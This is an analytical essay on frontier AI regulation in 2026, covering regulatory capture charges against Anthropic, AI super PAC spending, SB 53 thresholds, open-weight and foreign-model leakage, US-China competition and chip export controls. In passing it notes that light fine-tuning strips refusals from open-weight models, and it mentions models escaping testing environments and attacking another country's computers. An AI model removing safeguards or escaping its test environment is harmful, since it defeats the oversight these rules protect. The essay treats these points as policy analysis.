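David Sacks and Dario Amodei returned to the argument in August 2026. After the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs. Sacks then warned that a regulator would create long queues for government approval, and compared it to an American vehicle licensing office (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

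By then each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI complained that none of the existing laws or proposals required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Anthropic's leaked October draft drew similar criticism. A company can sincerely want a federal law and still prefer one that lets it make most of the important judgements itself.

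### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Public First started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards.

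The figures below come from federal filings collected by the writer Molly White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's non-profit parent; six Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
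| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Race for New York's 12th District | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Amodei gave $1 million of the employees' total. Both networks also have non-profit affiliates that don't have to name their donors. Public First's parent claimed to have raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), which would make Anthropic's gift a quarter of the total. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because a gift for other purposes lets a group spend more of its other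 money on campaigns.

Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on that race. Most of their other candidates won, but many would probably have won anyway, so the networks' success rates are weak evidence of their influence.

Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election also failed. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

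Meta set up its own committees, putting $45 million into American Tech Excellence and $20 million into a California group. By June both were dormant, and Meta's other committees had spent only $1.9 million, mostly on state races in Texas and Illinois. In October Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

According to the filings, Public First spent nearly $1 million backing Celeste Maloy of Utah. She later co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies such as Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic only supports rules it finds convenient, but the spending came before the bill, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose the candidate.

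### How convincing is the charge?

Sacks's version of the argument depends on Anthropic's motives, and the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic has repeatedly backed exemptions for smaller companies, which would undercut an attempt to harm them. If frontier rules reliably limited competition, other large developers should have welcomed them too, yet OpenAI's president helped fund the main campaign against the rules.

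A more serious charge is that companies can capture a regulator without corrupting it, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A regulator that supervises about five companies will learn most of what it knows from them, and may hire from them. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. California, New York and the EU have already built rules on safety frameworks that the leading developers wrote, so an entrant with a different approach to safety may have to describe it in its rivals' terms.

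People who support the same rule may even have opposite aims. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old theory about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed legal competition. On this view, sincere advocates can unknowingly help large developers.

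Rules on published weights could protect large incumbents far more than paperwork requirements could. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw its model, nobody could legally publish a frontier model for download, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. Companies that sell access would then lose some of their cheapest competitors, which would benefit them far more than a rival having to pay a $5 million legal bill. SB 53 has no such requirement, and Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights.

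Defenders of frontier rules can reply that training costs already keep most start-ups out. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, so a compliance bill of $1 million is a minor obstacle by comparison. Having no law would not help small companies catch up either, since the largest developers would still have their chips, customers and data.

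Kahn compares AI companies with San Francisco's restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would prefer to do without the rules. The comparison works less well for frontier AI, which has about five leading companies. Diners would hardly notice if a rule put off one new restaurant, but if a rule put off the only new frontier developer in three years, customers would lose their best chance of a sixth supplier.

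### A company about to cross the line

Suppose a frontier developer has $499 million in annual revenue and keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar as profit. If its revenue passes $500 million, SB 53 will treat it as a large frontier developer. Suppose the extra duties would then cost it $5 million a year. It would need another $16.7 million in revenue ($5 million ÷ 0.3) to cover that cost, so growing past the threshold would increase its profit only if its revenue rose above about $516 million.

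A company whose revenue grew as fast as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026 would close that gap in about eight days. A company growing by 3% a year would need more than a year, and might reasonably decide to keep its revenue where it was. But that company is unlikely to be the next challenger to OpenAI, so the defenders' reply holds up well for a law of this kind.

The case for the exemption is weaker if crossing the threshold also means waiting for permission. If approval delayed the company's next model by two months and cost it $40 million in profit, it would need $150 million of additional revenue, or 30% growth, to break even. A promising company might then turn down investment, or sell itself to a large incumbent that already has lawyers, auditors and an established relationship with the regulator. The exemption would then protect companies while they were small but discourage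 them from growing into independent competitors.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the new duties over two or three years and sharing the cost in proportion to spending. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on AI, a newcomer spends $1 billion, and each of the six needs a $5 million audit. The government could cover the $30 million total with a levy of about 0.06% on their combined spending of $51 billion. The newcomer would pay about $590,000 instead of $5 million, and each larger developer would pay about $5.9 million, a negligible increase relative to its spending.

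## Developers the rule does not reach

Leakage happens when frontier development moves to developers outside a rule, or when those developers overtake the ones inside it. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking into another. AI companies have less to gain by moving, since California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the chips are. The bigger worry is that someone else catches up:

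- A **foreign developer** trains its models in a country with different rules, or none.
- An **open-weight model**, whose developer has published the weights, spreads to people who have never dealt with that developer. They can modify it, and a little further training is often enough to remove its refusals.
- A **domestic developer below the trigger** builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling a larger one.

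These gaps can combine. A Chinese company might publish a model that an American start-up then adapts, and adapting it wouldn't make the start-up a frontier developer under SB 53. Lawmakers can deal with small domestic developers by letting a regulator designate dangerous models below the threshold, but they have much less power over foreign companies and published weights.

### The argument from competition with China

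In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the pace at the frontier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, gave the objection its bluntest form. Critics of frontier regulation often say the same about much weaker rules. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The rules slow domestic developers appreciably.
2. The domestic lead is small enough to lose.
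3. The foreign developers who took the lead would be less careful.
4. Losing the lead would raise the overall risk.

### How much do the rules slow anyone down?

The laws in force hardly slow developers, since none makes them wait for approval. The objection applies more strongly to Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would make them wait, and to proposals that are meant to slow development.

Suppose American developers lead by seven months, each releases a major model every four months, and a new law delays every release by one month. The effect depends on what a developer can do while it waits.

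If the law delays only a model's release, the staff and chips can move on to the next model. Every model comes out a month late, so the lead in public models drops by 14%, from seven months to six, and stays there.

If work on the next model can't begin until the regulator has approved the last one, each four-month cycle takes five months. The developer loses another month every cycle, and its lead is gone after seven cycles, or just under three years.

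Delays accumulate when they hold up something the next model needs. That could be staff, chips, revenue or the finished model itself, since developers now use their models to do research. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones, which might cause such a delay. With three such models a year, it would lose up to six weeks annually. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last about five years.

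A delay puts the leader at less of a disadvantage if the follower is copying it. A Chinese developer can't distil an American model that it can't yet use, so postponing the release by a month may also postpone the copy by a month.

### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models differ. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Measured in time, the gap looks larger. TIME cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that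 the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

The percentage gap in benchmark scores can shrink while the lag in time grows. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so a model that is months behind can score almost as well as the leader once both are near the top. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that developers keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

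The gap in computing power is much wider:

- **Single sites.** Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI.
- **National totals.** Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one.
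- **Chip production.** Huawei makes roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much as the United States that year.

The production gap is wider than the national gap because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, which they buy, rent abroad or smuggle in. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in compute. The forecast about compute has held up better than the one about models.

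A rough calculation shows how strange the combination is. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and everyone has the same algorithms, a country with a ninth of the compute can match a given capability after

ln 9 / ln 6 ≈ 1.23 years, or about 15 months.

The measured lag is about half that. The comparison is rough because national totals are a poor guide to any one training run, but distillation probably explains part of the difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks that stopping this, along with chip smuggling and cloud access, could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but if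 the estimate is even half right, copying shortens American developers' lead far more than a one-month wait would.

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute. As AI takes over more research, extra chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments running at once. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If the largest American developer controls a quarter of the country's compute, its advantage over a pooled Chinese effort would be only 2.25 to one, and the expected lag in the calculation above would fall from 15 months to about five. For now China seems to be doing the opposite. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of strong developers.

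### Would Chinese developers be less careful?

The Future of Life Institute's July grades support this premise only weakly. The Chinese companies scored well below the three American leaders, but so did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The index also gives credit for disclosure, which may count against companies that publish little in English. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, Dario Amodei discussed how readily DeepSeek's models generated information about bioweapons, but he runs a competitor, and those models are long out of date.

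China's 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for what their systems produce and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. These rules deal mostly with content, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore comply and still do little about a model that escapes during testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a draft Chinese law that tied extra scrutiny to training compute, as the American laws do, but a draft is weak evidence of what companies do.

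The leading Chinese developers are probably less careful on average than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is much less clear whether they are less careful than the American company most likely to move up if those three slowed down.

### Does a smaller lead raise the risk?

The argument here combines two of Amodei's fears. One is that a careless developer will cause an accident, which could happen whether that developer is first or third. The other is that a hostile government will use the best AI to dominate everyone else.

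In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Energy, factories, alliances and engineers matter too, and if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

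Much depends on whether recursive self-improvement gives the first country to achieve it a decisive advantage. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, treats this as the fundamental question in the debate over technology controls. If the effects arrive gradually, a country that loses a three-month lead can regain it. If they arrive suddenly, a three-month lead could be decisive, but a mistake made in a hurry could be too. A sudden takeoff therefore strengthens the case for both staying ahead and being careful, and people who use it to argue for only one are overlooking the other.

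The competition argument fails as an objection to current laws, because they barely slow anyone. It deserves to be taken seriously as an objection to rules that would delay developers from using each new model to build the next. Rhodium Group argues that, on Amodei's view of the danger, the United States could safely limit its own pace only if China slowed down at the same time.

### Models that anyone can download

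Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge much less for their best products than foreign competitors do, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than any regulator could inspect.

When foreign developers publish model weights, they limit how long a domestic rule can prevent misuse. If an American developer builds excellent filters against helping with weapons, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model seven months later, anyone can then download the Chinese model and train away its refusals. The seven months gained by the filters are long enough to repair a great many software flaws, but they help far less against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling new vaccines usually takes longer.

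A $1 million penalty is a weak remedy against a company with no staff or assets in California, and a court can't recall copies of the published weights. A ban on publishing frontier weights in the United States could make matters worse, because businesses that now use American open models would have a reason to switch to Chinese ones. The risk would remain, and American regulators would lose what influence they had.

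Governments can also refuse to buy products built on foreign open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their examples of American users included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). A procurement ban can protect government systems from hidden flaws and give contractors a reason to pay for a supervised model. It does not stop criminals from using the banned models, because they don't sell to the government. It could also cover harmless models unless officials based it on test results instead of nationality.

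### Rules for everyone who sells in a market

A government can regulate any model offered within its borders, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. A foreign company that places a general-purpose model on the European market has the same duties as a European one and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rule based on where a company is headquartered can't treat domestic and foreign developers alike in this way.

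A rule tied to market access works only if developers want access to that market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that the UK lacks both the EU's market-shaping power and the United States' direct influence over the industry. A developer can also stay out of a market, as Meta did when it withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024. That protects European users from the product but not from a virus that someone makes with it in another country. The rule also does not reach a company that uses its model only internally, because the company has put nothing on the market.

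The European threshold can miss Chinese models too. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission would have had to designate the model individually to bring it under the systemic-risk rules.

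### Control of chips and cloud computing

Developers everywhere need advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas goods covered by nuclear export rules each have six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes making access to chips conditional on safety. At home, a government could allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Internationally, an agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the best chips.

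The condition would give foreign developers a reason to adopt safeguards. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train across many scattered sites. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute makes that concern more pressing than it was in 2024.

Current export controls, by contrast, restrict China however careful its developers are. On 15 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to American chips. Chinese companies had legally been getting as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains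 that data centres now need a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

By the earlier arithmetic, if Chinese developers lost a quarter of their compute and found no replacement, better algorithms would take about two months to make up for it. That is twice the lead that a developer would lose through the hypothetical one-month wait. A government that wants both safety testing and a lead can use chip controls to offset the delay from testing, at least for a while.

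The controls could easily weaken. The United States has decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip. Tang and Tran (2026) say in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this helps Chinese companies make up their chip shortage in the short term. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling chip components looks like a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of a scarce type of memory in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

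Rhodium Group compared two policies, using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let China rent American compute | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict export controls make a large difference in 2027. By 2030, China's ability to make chips matters about as much as US policy, and if China had its own chips, it would have little reason to accept safety conditions in exchange for American chips. Export controls also do nothing to make a developer careful, and a laboratory short of chips may cut its safety testing first.

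### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between governments could bind developers on both sides, and the United States and China have at least started talking. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Through it, one government could learn that the other's models were attacking its computers, and a warning of that kind would have been useful to Australia in June.

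Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but nothing reported from the talks requires developers in either country to do anything. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

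*As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about the dangers, so they have some shared interest in a firmer deal. Export controls complicate such a deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible, but also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown proposed by the country in the lead, together with a chip embargo, was meant to preserve that lead. Offering to relax some controls in return for verified safety measures would address that suspicion, but the United States could not easily take back the compute it gave up.

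Verification is difficult, but satellites can help by showing that a large data centre exists. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to identify the working buildings at Horinger, partly by spotting moving fans and water vapour, and estimated their power use from the cooling equipment. They put the computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside to find out, and each government would suspect them of spying.

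### When other countries copy a rule

The competition argument assumes that a domestic law won't change foreign rules. But if the law makes other countries more likely to adopt something similar, that benefit could outweigh the harm from losing ground to foreign competitors. Suppose an American law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from domestic developers by 0.8 percentage points but, by shrinking their lead, raises the chance from foreign developers by 1 point. By itself, the law raises the total risk by 0.2 points. If a Chinese version would cut the risk by 1.2 points, the American law is worth passing if the chance that it prompts China to follow is above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

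These numbers are invented, but governments and companies do copy one another. New York and Illinois followed California within about a year, and 11 developers followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. China's 2021 law on personal data borrowed heavily from the EU's GDPR. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those Western developers had made earlier that year. These measures are all easier to accept than a rule that delays a country's best models, so they don't show that China would copy compulsory testing before release.

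A law's design affects how easily other countries can adopt it. China will not let the US Commerce Department license Chinese inspectors, but it could run a published test for whether a model escapes from its testing environment. The United States could share such tests without revealing how its companies train their models. It would have to be more careful with tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons, since a detailed test could itself help someone build them.
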